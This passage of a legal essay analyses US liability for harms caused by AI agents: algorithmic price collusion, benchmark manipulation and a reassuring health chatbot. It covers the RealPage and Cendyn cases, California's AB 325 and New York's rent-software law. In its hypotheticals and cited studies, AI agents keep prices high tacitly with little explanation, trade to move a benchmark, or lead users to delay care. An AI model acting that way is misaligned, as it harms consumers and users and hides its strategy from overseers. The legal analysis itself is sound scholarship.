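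That leaves the programs themselves. A company is responsible for what its employees do, so it might also be responsible for what its software does, but Harrington thinks that someone or something at the firm would still need the required state of mind. He uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that software lacks it. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols, and so gives correct answers to questions he doesn't understand. If programs work the same way, two of them can't have a mutual understanding about prices. Harrington adds that even a program capable of understanding would have to grasp what the other program was thinking, and he doubts that a court would accept that it could.

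This premise is the most vulnerable, and it can be attacked without refuting Searle, because contract law does not require understanding. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Gervais and Nay point out that US statutes on electronic commerce go further and recognise contracts that "electronic agents" form without human review. The owner's decision to deploy the system supplies the intent.

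If two agents can bind their owners to a supply contract, it would be odd to hold that the same agents can exchange promises about prices without forming a contract, a combination or a conspiracy. A court could reply that a "conscious commitment" requires a conscious person. But a firm could then enforce the promises in its agent's supply contracts while disowning the agent's promises about prices when prosecuted.

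Harrington's conclusion therefore holds for the programs he had in mind, which only watch each other's prices, but it is doubtful for agents that write to each other. In a 2026 essay, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp still maintains that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether the law could reach companies that tell their agents to maximise profit and leave them to work out among themselves that price competition is unprofitable. The leading cases don't answer this, because none of them depended on messages between agents.

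### When people supply the common understanding

The easiest case is *United States v. Topkins*. David Topkins, who worked for an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in 2015 to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace. He had agreed with competitors to coordinate prices, and he wrote code that made his firm's pricing software follow the agreement. Because people had agreed before the software did anything, a court didn't need a theory of machine intent.

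Claims against software vendors are harder because the sellers may never have spoken to one another. Claimants usually allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a central firm (the hub). Hovenkamp describes how a vendor can become a hub. At first, sellers report their costs, prices and sales to the vendor, which sends back aggregated figures. This information exchange is often lawful, although a court may treat it as supporting evidence of price-fixing. If the vendor then gets each seller to commit to its recommended price, Hovenkamp thinks the arrangement becomes price-fixing, even though the sellers have promised one another nothing.

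Courts have generally wanted more evidence that the spokes are connected to each other. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* describes a California case about rent software from Yardi Systems. The court found no evidence that the software used one landlord's confidential data to advise another. Each landlord had an agreement with Yardi, but nothing connected the landlords to each other, and the claim failed.

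The litigation over RealPage, which also sells software to landlords, had more to work with. *Operational Agency* summarises the Justice Department's complaint of August 2024. Competing landlords gave RealPage nonpublic data, including the rents in signed leases and expected occupancy, and the software turned the pooled data into a recommended rent for each flat. A landlord that wanted to charge something else had to justify itself, and RealPage's "pricing advisors" took up disagreements. In a separate class action, a federal court in Tennessee had already refused in 2023 to dismiss the claims about ordinary rental housing, though it did dismiss those about student housing. The court noted that the landlords agreed to set prices from a pool of rivals' data and reasonably believed that their rivals were doing the same. That belief comes close to a meeting of minds. (The ruling concerned only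 whether the allegations were good enough to proceed, so it didn't establish that they were true.)

Most of the defendants have since settled. Dozens of landlords agreed in 2025 to pay about $142 million in the class action and to stop sharing such data with RealPage. The Justice Department obtained a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, against RealPage. Under the terms the department announced in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' current nonpublic data to set rents, and its models may train on such data only once it is at least a year old. In July 2026 the department negotiated another decree with Willow Bridge, a property manager. According to the department, Willow Bridge and other landlords had also discussed rents, pricing strategies and their RealPage settings directly with one another. Hovenkamp notes that this decree prohibits even exchanges of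 pricing information between landlords who are in a position to talk about prices.

By contrast, in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) in a panel opinion by Judge Carlos Bea. Hotel guests had sued several casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had independently licensed room-pricing software from Cendyn Group and a related company. The hotels didn't have to accept the recommended prices but usually did, and an "autopilot" feature could load the prices directly into a hotel's system. According to MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed* (2025), the court required a causal link between the challenged agreements and a restraint of trade, and found that nothing in the licences restrained the hotels' pricing. The law firm WSGR reads the ruling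 as protecting a firm that subscribes independently, even when it knows that its competitors use the same algorithm.

That last point matters most for a deployer. In many areas of law, knowing more about a risk makes a firm's legal position worse. But under *Cendyn*, a hotel isn't liable merely because it knows what software its rivals use and expects everyone's prices to rise.

Hovenkamp calls the Ninth Circuit's approach "quite wrong". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) describes the guests as alleging that the software drew on the hotels' nonpublic pricing information. That description leaves open whether the software used one hotel's data to advise another. A program that uses the Wynn's confidential data to advise the Wynn is an ordinary business tool. Using that data to advise Caesars would resemble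 the conduct alleged in RealPage, but SCOCAblog reports that the courts saw no evidence of this. Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* (2026) records that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' case on April 20, 2026. The dismissal therefore stands, though the refusal doesn't mean that the Court agrees with the ruling.

Hovenkamp and SCOCAblog differ on why RealPage was in more trouble than Cendyn. Hovenkamp stresses the landlords' commitment to follow the recommendations. On that view, a deployer would need to know whether it can freely reject a price. SCOCAblog stresses the pooled data, in which case the deployer would need to know whose data produced the price, which it can't see from the recommendation. The settlements concentrate on data, so a cautious deployer should at least ask its vendor about that.

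### California's attempt to go further

California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, with AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The first draft of the bill would have prohibited several competitors in a market from using the same pricing algorithm, whatever data it used, but legislators removed that provision. The final law forbids businesses from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's prices. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or influence a price.

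AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case, because a claimant no longer has to allege facts that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. That helps because a claimant usually can't see the software or the vendor's records until a judge has let the case proceed. To win, the claimant must still prove the agreement or the coercion.

Hovenkamp and SCOCAblog disagree about whether AB 325 would have changed the result in *Cendyn*. Hovenkamp thinks it would, citing the ban on coercion, but by his own account the hotels were free to reject the software's prices, which makes coercion hard to establish. SCOCAblog thinks the law wouldn't reach *Cendyn*, partly because the software didn't exchange competitor data. That reason is weak because SCOCAblog also says the law's definition doesn't distinguish public from nonpublic data, so a program that reads rivals' room rates off their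 websites might well qualify. SCOCAblog's stronger reason is that the hotels had no agreement with each other, and the final version of AB 325 still requires one unless there was coercion.

A complaint filed in California in June 2026 may help settle how far the law goes. It concerns petrol station software that, in the words Hovenkamp quotes, "uses data from competing gas stations to recommend fuel prices". The software can also send new prices directly to the pumps and roadside signs. It seems to fit the definition of a common pricing algorithm, so the dispute will probably be about whether the stations agreed to anything or came under pressure. Hovenkamp reports no ruling. Direct control of the pumps may help show that the stations let the software set their prices, but the hotels' autopilot did something similar and the Ninth Circuit wasn't persuaded.

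New York has passed its own law on rent-setting software, and EU law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. But under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a claimant who can't find an agreement between people has to look for one elsewhere in the firm.

### Whose intent could count

A company has no mind of its own, so US law attributes its employees' intent to it. In 1909, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a corporation can be guilty of a crime because of what its employees did. The employee must generally have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Basic Construction Co.* (1983), an appeals court held that a corporation may be criminally responsible for employees' antitrust violations even if they acted against company policy or express instructions.

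If courts treated a pricing agent like that sales manager, a line in its prompt saying "do not collude" would be no defence either. Whether they should is disputed. *Operational Agency* argues that a program can't be an agent in the legal sense, because agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Gervais and Nay answer that courts can apply the logic of agency law without that relationship. A principal who gives an agent a broad mandate normally bears the risk of what the agent does with it. On that view, "maximise profit" is about as broad a mandate as a firm could give, and the firm shouldn't avoid liability because the agent pursued it in an unexpected way.

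A court can also establish a company's guilty mind by combining what its employees separately knew, under the "collective knowledge" doctrine. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. Federal law required the bank to report withdrawals above that amount, and it didn't. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, and the appeals court approved. The rationale is that large companies divide information among departments, and they shouldn't be able to avoid knowing something by making sure that nobody has all of it.

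The objection is that a firm shouldn't be found guilty by adding together what several innocent people knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, another federal appeals court rejected an instruction that let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining the innocent knowledge of different employees. This objection is strong when the law requires a purpose. Suppose one employee knows that the agent matches every price cut, and another knows that the station across the road has bought similar software. Together they know why prices are high, but neither has agreed to anything. Combining what people inside one firm know doesn't establish the connection between two firms that a section 1 claim requires.

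*Operational Agency* proposes that courts look at the system instead, using its goal as evidence of what its makers and users intended, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. The method is strongest in the paper's analysis of RealPage, where the complaint described software that collected rivals' secrets and discouraged landlords from departing from its prices. A court can infer a purpose from those features because people chose them. The paper would also treat a firm as knowing about a risk if the firm's own logs contained warnings of it.

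It works much less well on two independent pricing agents. Nearly every honest retailer shares their goal of long-run profit, so that goal isn't evidence of an agreement. The logs might contain a note about avoiding a price war, but a human manager may lawfully write the same note. *Operational Agency* concedes that some emergent behaviour may be hard to attribute to any particular design choice, and it would find no fault if a reasonable developer couldn't have predicted the behaviour and the safeguards were sound.

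Gervais and Nay rely more on what the system does. They list five factors that favour treating its conduct as intentional:

- It chooses its own means, without real-time human control.
- It keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.
- Its design encourages people to rely on it.
- Nobody can explain its behaviour, including its designers.
- It operates in a risky field such as finance or healthcare, or deals with vulnerable people.

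To test persistence, researchers asked an agent to build a small web server, then sabotaged the work with missing files, blocked permissions and similar faults. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the goal with an easier one. The researchers compare this with how a criminal court infers purpose when someone meets an obstacle and tries another route.

The usual complaint is that this effectively makes the software a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that the firm still pays, that the software gains no rights, and that a finding of intent in one area of law needn't carry over to another. Their reply is convincing on that point, but it doesn't show that the factors measure the right intent. An agent that persistently pursues profit shows an intent to make money, which section 1 doesn't prohibit. The factors about opacity and risky fields are reasons to hold a firm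 responsible when nobody can prove intent, not evidence of intent. A court that relied on them would be applying something closer to negligence or strict liability while calling it intent. Gervais and Nay are wary of extending the approach to criminal law, where they would keep prosecution as a backstop.

### Whether the law should insist on intent

The best reason to keep the agreement requirement is that it gives firms fair warning. Price-fixing is a crime, and people can obey a rule against making deals with rivals because they know when they are making one. A rule against prices that are too high would be harder to obey, because an honest seller with high costs can charge the same price as a colluder with low costs. Harrington points out that such uncertainty would also weaken deterrence, because firms wouldn't know whether their conduct would lead to a conviction.

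A rule that punished parallel prices would also catch useful behaviour. A station may watch its rivals closely to undercut them, and software can help sellers match supply to demand. SCOCAblog says the Chicago School, a long tradition in US antitrust thinking, prefers too little regulation to too much for roughly these reasons. SCOCAblog doesn't share that preference, but it accepts that a broad ban on shared pricing tools would also have banned harmless uses. In its view, this is why California's legislators narrowed AB 325.

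However, requiring an agreement rewards firms for delegating pricing to AI agents. Suppose two managers in the market that Fish and colleagues simulated phone each other and fix the monopoly price. Each firm's profit rises by about half, and the managers have committed a crime. Now suppose they instead install agents that reach the same price without exchanging a message. The firms earn the same extra profit and customers pay the same price, but nobody has broken section 1. The law professor Louis Kaplow has noted the irony that antitrust law punishes firms heavily for helping one another to coordinate prices, yet permits the coordination if they manage it without help. Human sellers often need that help. If pricing agents don't, the exception could cover much more coordination than the judges who created it had reason to expect.

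The problem of proof has also changed. Courts turned to evidence of communication because they couldn't observe why a manager raised a price. Harrington observes that a program's pricing strategy can in principle be inspected, so he proposes an outright ban on certain algorithms. An investigator can feed a program invented prices and see whether it punishes a rival's price cut. Nobody can reliably run that test on a manager who knows what the questions are for. The test also works on a language model, though less conclusively.

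These points support keeping intent as the standard for sending people to prison, but they give much less support to making it the only standard. A civil rule could require a firm to test its agent, or to change an agent that had failed a test, without accusing anyone of conspiracy, and the firm would know in advance what it had to do.

### Intent in the three test cases

The two petrol retailers have almost certainly not violated section 1. They never communicated, and their agents communicated only through prices. The result would be the same if each retailer had simulated the market beforehand and known what to expect. It might change if both bought their agents from one vendor that pooled their confidential sales data, if both promised the vendor to charge whatever it recommended, or if the agents began writing to each other. In the last case, the retailers would have to argue that messages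 between their systems were not communication between the retailers themselves. Under AB 325, the retailers' separate agents probably don't amount to a common pricing algorithm. Two agents built on the same language model, each reading the other station's prices, might qualify under a broad reading of "any methodology", but a claimant would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

Section 1 doesn't apply to the investment fund, because the fund acted alone. But where a law against market manipulation requires an intent to move the price, the proposals to infer intent from behaviour are more useful against the fund than against the retailers. One trader can manipulate a market alone, so the evidence can come from one system. If the loss-making trades stop when the fund takes the contracts away, it is hard to see those trades as anything but a means of moving the benchmark. A court would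 still have to attribute that aim to the fund. Gervais and Nay would probably do so, given how freely the agent chose its methods and how risky the field is. The collective knowledge doctrine would help less, because even if a court combined what the fund's desks knew, the fund might have known that something strange was happening without anyone there intending it.

An intent standard helps the chatbot's users least. The company wanted to answer health questions, and no one there wanted a patient to put off seeing a doctor. Gervais and Nay suggest that a deliberate decision to make a product inspire reliance can substitute for an intent to harm. If the company had tuned its chatbot to sound reassuring because reassured users came back more often, a claimant could point to that decision and to the person who made it. Without such a decision, a claimant has no evidence of intent, however many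 of the 2 million users are harmed.

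## Recklessness: securities law and the deployer who did not look

US securities fraud law also requires a guilty state of mind, but in most courts recklessness is enough. This could matter to the investment fund because somebody there may have had reason to worry about the trades that moved the benchmark, even though nobody planned them.

### What scienter requires

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes it unlawful to use "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Rule 10b-5, the main rule under that section, bans schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements of important facts, and business practices that operate as a fraud. Neither text explicitly states what the defendant must have known or intended, but courts require a guilty state of mind, which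 lawyers call scienter.

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), concerned an accounting firm accused of not looking. Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, had persuaded customers to invest in high-yield "escrow" accounts that didn't exist. The fraud came to light in 1968 through a note he left when he killed himself. His customers sued Ernst & Ernst, which had audited the brokerage for two decades. Nay had a rule that nobody else could open his mail, even when he was away. The customers argued that if the firm had done a proper audit, it would have discovered and reported this rule, and the resulting investigation would have exposed the fraud. They accused the firm of "inexcusable negligence" and expressly said they were not accusing it of fraud.

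An appeals court accepted the theory and would have held the auditors liable for breaching a duty to inquire, if inquiry would have exposed or prevented the fraud. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that words such as "manipulative" and "device" describe deliberate conduct, and that where Congress wanted investors to recover for negligence or innocent mistakes, it had said so elsewhere in the securities statutes. An investor who sues for damages under section 10(b) must therefore show an "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". If auditors, whose job is to examine the books, aren't liable under this section for examining them badly, a fund that merely neglected to test its trading agent isn't liable either.

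In a footnote, the Court left open whether recklessness might also be enough. It did so again in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), but noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted recklessness in some form. The most widely used definition comes from a 1977 appeals court decision, *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical*. It requires an extreme departure from ordinary care, and a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or that was "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it".

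Courts disagree about what the words about obviousness mean. The Ninth Circuit treats recklessness as a form of intent and since 1999 has looked for "deliberate recklessness", so an obvious danger is mainly evidence of what the defendant really knew. The Second Circuit, which covers New York and hears many securities cases, is somewhat less demanding. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000) it listed several things that can show recklessness, including a failure to check information that the defendant had a duty to monitor. On that view, a firm can be reckless for not looking, provided some other rule required it to look.

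Private claimants face a further problem. A 1995 statute requires an investor's complaint to state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs*, the Court held that a reasonable person must find that inference at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The investor normally has to write the complaint without seeing the firm's internal records. For an AI system, the innocent explanation is unusually strong, because it is quite likely that the agent found the strategy by itself and nobody noticed. The SEC doesn't face this pleading rule and can demand records before it brings a case, so it is more likely than a private investor to succeed against the fund.

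### Where the SEC can rely on negligence

The SEC can also use a provision that doesn't require scienter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) involved a manager at a New York brokerage who supervised two salesmen who were telling investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care franchise company, would have a new small car on the market within six weeks. Lawn-A-Mat had no such plans and was losing money. Its lawyer telephoned the manager twice to say that the salesmen's statements were false, and the manager's own files on the company also suggested this. The manager promised that the statements would stop, but he only told one of the salesmen about the complaint and asked him to contact the lawyer.

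The SEC asked for an injunction under section 10(b) and under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. The Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b), as a private investor must, and under section 17(a)(1), which bans schemes to defraud. The SEC need not prove scienter under section 17(a)(2), which bans obtaining money through untrue or misleading statements, or section 17(a)(3), which bans business practices that operate as a fraud on the purchaser. The Court thought the wording of section 17(a)(3) referred to the effect on investors, not the culpability of whoever caused it.

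That seems well suited to emergent effects, which often have no culprit, but section 17(a) applies only to sellers, and most appeals courts have refused to let private investors sue under it. The fund's agent may be buying when it moves the benchmark. Even when it sells, the people who lose most are on the other side of the fund's contracts and may never have bought anything from the fund. The SEC could still try section 17(a)(3) if, for instance, the agent pushed up a share price and then sold its shares at the inflated price.

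### Recklessness and wilful blindness

The US Supreme Court has made wilful blindness harder to prove than recklessness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Hong Kong company Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. The fryer had no US patent markings because Pentalpha had bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer would infringe any US patent, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no problem, but SEB had a US patent and sued.

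The law on inducing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge, but the Court accepted wilful blindness as a substitute. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A defendant who merely knew of a substantial risk was reckless, which isn't enough. Pentalpha lost because it withheld information from its lawyer and chose an overseas model to copy.

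A fund could do much the same with its trading agent. Suppose it hires a consultant to test the agent in a simulated market but leaves out the benchmark contracts. The consultant sees ordinary trading and writes a reassuring report. If the fund's managers left the contracts out because they thought the contracts probably changed the agent's behaviour, they would have trouble distinguishing their conduct from Pentalpha's.

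Simply never running a test involves no deliberate action, or at least none that a claimant can easily point to, and a firm that has never thought about a risk can't believe it is highly probable. Failing to test amounts to wilful blindness only when someone already suspects the answer and acts to avoid it, for example by cancelling a planned simulation. Failing to test can be reckless even if no one blocked an inquiry, because awareness of a serious risk is enough. Both standards therefore depend on what people at the firm knew or suspected before they decided not to test.

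### Three funds that skip the test

Suppose three funds launch the same trading agent. None of them tested it in a simulated market with and without the contracts, which would have revealed that it trades to move the benchmark.

An analyst at one fund has circulated the simulation by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, in which a learning program accepted worse trades to profit from its benchmark contracts. The fund therefore knows that such things happen. Whether it knows of a serious risk in its own case depends on its share of the trading volume behind the benchmark. A fund with a thousandth of the volume can sensibly conclude that its agent couldn't move the benchmark much, but a fund with a fifth can't. If the larger fund launches the agent anyway, without testing it or limiting how it trades when the benchmark is at stake, a claimant has a good argument that it knew the danger and went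 ahead. An argument for wilful blindness would be weak, because the fund could know that something can happen without believing that it probably does.

At the second fund, a risk officer warns the head of trading in a memo that the agent keeps losing money just when its trades can affect the benchmark, and that the contracts gain each time. The head of trading is now in a position close to that of the manager in *Aaron*. The trial judge in that case found that the manager had intentionally failed to stop statements he knew to be false, and that this was scienter. The appeals court hadn't reviewed that finding, so the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding the point. A head of trading who forwards the memo to the software vendor and leaves the agent running has done about as much as the manager did. One who thinks the risk officer is probably right and cancels the comparison so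 that no result exists also meets both parts of the *Global-Tech* test.

But a head of trading who rejects the warning may be wrong without being reckless if he has looked into the losses, concluded that they have another cause and written down why. If the risk officer never sends the memo, the claimant has to either show that the risk officer's knowledge counts as the fund's or rely on the disputed doctrine of collective knowledge.

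Nobody at the third fund has read anything or warned anyone, so a claimant has to prove that the danger was too obvious to miss, which may be possible. Banks paid billions of dollars in fines for rigging LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, and every professional trader knows that a firm with contracts tied to a benchmark is tempted to move it. It is fairly easy to infer that a program told to maximise the combined profit might move it too. A specialist fund would struggle to explain why it never made that inference, while a small family firm that bought the agent as a finished product might be believed. Even for the specialist, "must have been aware" is harder to prove than "should have been aware", and a fund that honestly did not see the danger still has a defence in a court that treats recklessness as a form of intent.

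But the third fund may not stay ignorant. Each time the agent moves the benchmark, the accounts show a loss on the trades and a larger gain on the contracts. If this happens once or twice, it could be coincidence. After a year, a manager who signs the accounts without asking about the pattern is ignoring an obvious sign. Recklessness is therefore easier to prove about the decision to keep an agent running than about the decision to launch it, at least when the effect appears in the deployer's own accounts.

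None of this reasoning carries over to the petrol retailers, since section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement however much they knew.

### When manipulation requires a purpose

The three funds may also escape liability because manipulation can require more than recklessness. Buying shares, unlike lying to investors, is not wrong in itself, so often only the purpose of a purchase separates manipulation from ordinary trading. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, cites a federal decision on the futures markets under which a claimant must show that the accused had the "purpose or conscious object" of influencing prices. None of the three funds had that purpose when it launched its agent.

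The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures and many other derivatives, has a wider rule. Since 2011, its Rule 180.1 has covered manipulative schemes carried out "intentionally or recklessly". The rule could well cover the fund's benchmark contracts. But in 2015, in a case about Kraft's wheat trading, a federal court in Illinois held that it covers only fraudulent conduct. So the regulator would have to argue that the agent's trades deceived others about supply and demand, and that someone at the fund was reckless about this.

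The SEC's 2014 case against Athena Capital Research shows how much easier such a case is to make when people design the strategy. Athena was a high-frequency trading firm, whose programs bought and sold shares within fractions of a second. Nasdaq sets the official closing price of many shares in an auction at the end of the day. When the auction had more buyers than sellers, Athena would agree to sell shares in it, then buy the shares it needed with a burst of orders in the last two seconds of trading before the auction. Those purchases pushed up the price Athena received in the auction. When the auction had more sellers than buyers, Athena did the reverse.

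The SEC found that Athena had done this on almost every trading day over about six months in 2009, in breach of section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. Athena paid $1 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its staff had called the program "Gravy" and discussed its effect on prices in emails. As in *Topkins*, the evidence of intent came from what people had done. They had chosen to trade in the final two seconds, written the code to do it and talked about the result.

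Suppose Athena had instead given a learning program the same positions and told it to maximise the day's profit. The program might have learned by itself to trade in the final two seconds. The closing prices would have been just as wrong, but an investigator would have found no code that singled out those seconds and no emails about them, only an instruction to make money. The fund in the second test case is in the same situation.

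### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee predicted this difficulty. He argues that tests of intent rely on evidence people leave behind, such as emails and testimony, and that an opaque AI system leaves none. We also can't infer much about its deployers' intent from what it does, since they may not have been able to foresee it. He calls tests of whether someone meant to bring about an outcome, as in market manipulation, "effect intent" tests, and thinks they will rarely be satisfied when the system is a black box.

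His remedy is to vary the standard according to how closely people supervise the system and how well they can understand it. If the system only contributes to a person's decision, the usual tests of intent apply. As the system becomes more autonomous and harder to understand, the claimant has to prove less about intent. Liability then depends on how transparent the system is, what limits its makers or users placed on it, and how vigilantly they monitored it.

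Under this approach, if the fund's agent only suggests trades and a trader approves each one after reading a usable explanation, a court would ask what the trader meant to do. If the agent trades alone and nobody can explain its trades, the court would ask whether the fund limited the agent's trading around the benchmark and whether anyone was monitoring it. A fund that did neither could be liable even if no one there wanted to move a price. This is an advantage over ordinary scienter, which lets the fund defend itself by pointing to how little it understood.

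One objection is that courts can't adopt this scale on their own under section 10(b). *Hochfelder* derived the scienter requirement from the words of the statute and held that the SEC's rule can't go further than those words. A standard based on how carefully a firm constrained and monitored its agent looks a lot like the negligence theory the Court rejected. Congress could adopt the scale, but an appeals court would probably reverse a judge who applied it to a 10(b) claim.

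Firms could also game it. A fund that wants the usual intent test back can pay someone to approve its agent's trades. If the agent proposes 5,000 trades a day, an approver working eight hours has less than six seconds for each. The approver would intend nothing and understand little, but the fund would look supervised. A court would have to measure whether the supervision could have caught anything, which is harder than checking that it existed. Transparency has a similar problem now that agents write notes in plain English, because people can read an agent's notes and still not understand the agent. The pricing agents in earlier experiments, for example, often kept prices high while writing hardly anything about it.

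Bathaee rejects strict liability partly because a firm that can't foresee what an AI system will do can't take precautions against it. But limits and monitoring are precautions, and his own scale rewards firms for taking them. If a firm can take them without foreseeing the exact outcome, this argument against strict liability is much weaker.

Scholars have made more use of the scale's two variables than legislators have. Gervais and Nay include both among their factors for treating an AI system's conduct as intentional, and *Operational Agency* looks at safeguards. New York's legislators chose a single standard for everyone who uses a certain kind of software, whether or not a person reviews its recommendations.

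### New York's rent-software law

Section 340-b of New York's General Business Law took effect on December 15, 2025. According to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), it was the first state law to bar setting rents by algorithm. It treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if they "knowingly or with reckless disregard" set rents or other lease terms on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". The law does not require proof that the landlord agreed to anything with another landlord.

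The New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a coordinating function as collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers who are independent of each other, processing that information by computer, and recommending rents or other terms to an owner or manager. The text exempts products that set rents under rent stabilisation or affordable housing programmes.

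A landlord therefore has to find out where the software gets its data, but not whether rents are rising or whether competitors use the same product. This is much easier to answer than the questions a petrol retailer faces, and one email to the vendor is often enough. It is also a rather blunt question, because the definition makes no exception for public data. JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* points out that the definition doesn't distinguish old data from current data either, and that a landlord may violate the law merely by using a recommendation as a basis for its decision. The federal settlement with RealPage is more lenient about old data.

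The law doesn't define "reckless disregard", and it isn't entirely clear what the landlord must be reckless about. Every landlord knows it is setting a rent, so the sensible reading is that the landlord must know, or recklessly ignore, that the software draws on other landlords' data. New York's Penal Law, whose definitions normally apply to crimes in other statutes too, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If courts use that definition, a landlord has a defence if it never wondered about the data, but only a weak one if it wondered and didn't ask.

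This knowledge requirement produces some odd results. During the legislative debate, one of the bill's sponsors conceded that small landlords who use ChatGPT to analyse rents on the internet "may fit the profile of price fixing". RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) emphasises this concession. RealPage has an obvious interest in making the law look absurd, but the example is fair. Somebody who asks a chatbot to compare the neighbours' rents knows whose data it is using, so the requirement gives that person no protection, while it protects a landlord with 5,000 flats and opaque software as long as nobody there has asked the vendor how the software works.

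RealPage's New York customers can hardly say they were unaware of the risk, because RealPage told them that the law prohibits the use of its product. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $1 million for a company and up to four years in prison for an individual.

The law may cover emergent effects that section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't. Suppose the two petrol stations were apartment buildings, each with its own agent that reads the other's advertised rents and recommends a rent to its owner. Neither owner has contacted the other. Under section 340-b, each owner may still have made an unlawful "agreement", since each knows that their agent uses the other's rents. Read literally, the section might not cover an agent that sets the rent itself instead of recommending one, although the legislators are unlikely to have wanted to reward more automation.

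### The injunction in RealPage v. James

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. It said that its software gives advice about rents and that a state may not ban advice because of its content. It asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. According to May (2026), in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*, James replied that the company was trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech.

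On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni issued a preliminary injunction against the provision on landlords. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech (roughly, speech in the course of business), which the Constitution protects less strongly. She therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between a law and its goals, rather than the standard RealPage had asked for, and found that the provision would probably fail even this test. She called the decision a "close call" and, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to prevail.

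Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state has asked the judge to reconsider and lift the injunction. RealPage opposed the request in late October, the latest reported step, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The injunction is temporary and doesn't finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

The ruling rests on speech grounds, so it doesn't cast doubt on recklessness as a standard for people who use algorithms. But the state might find it easier to show the required fit for a law that punished landlords only for knowingly or recklessly using rivals' confidential data, because that law would cover much less ordinary advice and wouldn't apply to the ChatGPT landlord. It would also lose most of what section 340-b added to section 1, because using independent agents that watch each other's public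 prices would be lawful again.

### Whether the standard rewards ignorance

The central objection to recklessness as a standard for deployers is that firms that avoid learning of a risk can be legally safer than firms that learn of it and don't fully deal with it. The three funds used the same agent and did the same damage, yet at launch the fund with the well-read analyst was in more legal danger than the fund that knew nothing. This gives firms a reason to keep their analysts away from their trading agents. The New York landlord who never asks about data benefits from not knowing in the same way.

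Defenders of the standard can reply that a firm can't claim ignorance of an obvious risk, and that the doctrine of wilful blindness covers a firm that arranges not to know. These replies are fairly good in the fund's case. People in finance have known about benchmark rigging for years, the pattern keeps recurring in the accounts, and somebody would probably have to suppress a question sooner or later. What counts as obvious also changes over time, so a firm gains less by not having read an experiment once it is common knowledge in its industry.

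The replies are much weaker for the health chatbot. In personal injury cases, recklessness matters mainly for punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, so a patient might well want to prove it. But a delay in care for one user in 20,000 isn't obvious to anyone, because the transcripts look safe and the accounts don't show the harm. A manager who refuses to fund a comparison of users' outcomes does so deliberately, but may have thought the harm merely possible. Some harm was nearly certain with so many users, but that is true of most useful medical products. A court would probably want proof that the manager believed something more specific, such as that the rate of harm was high enough to act on.

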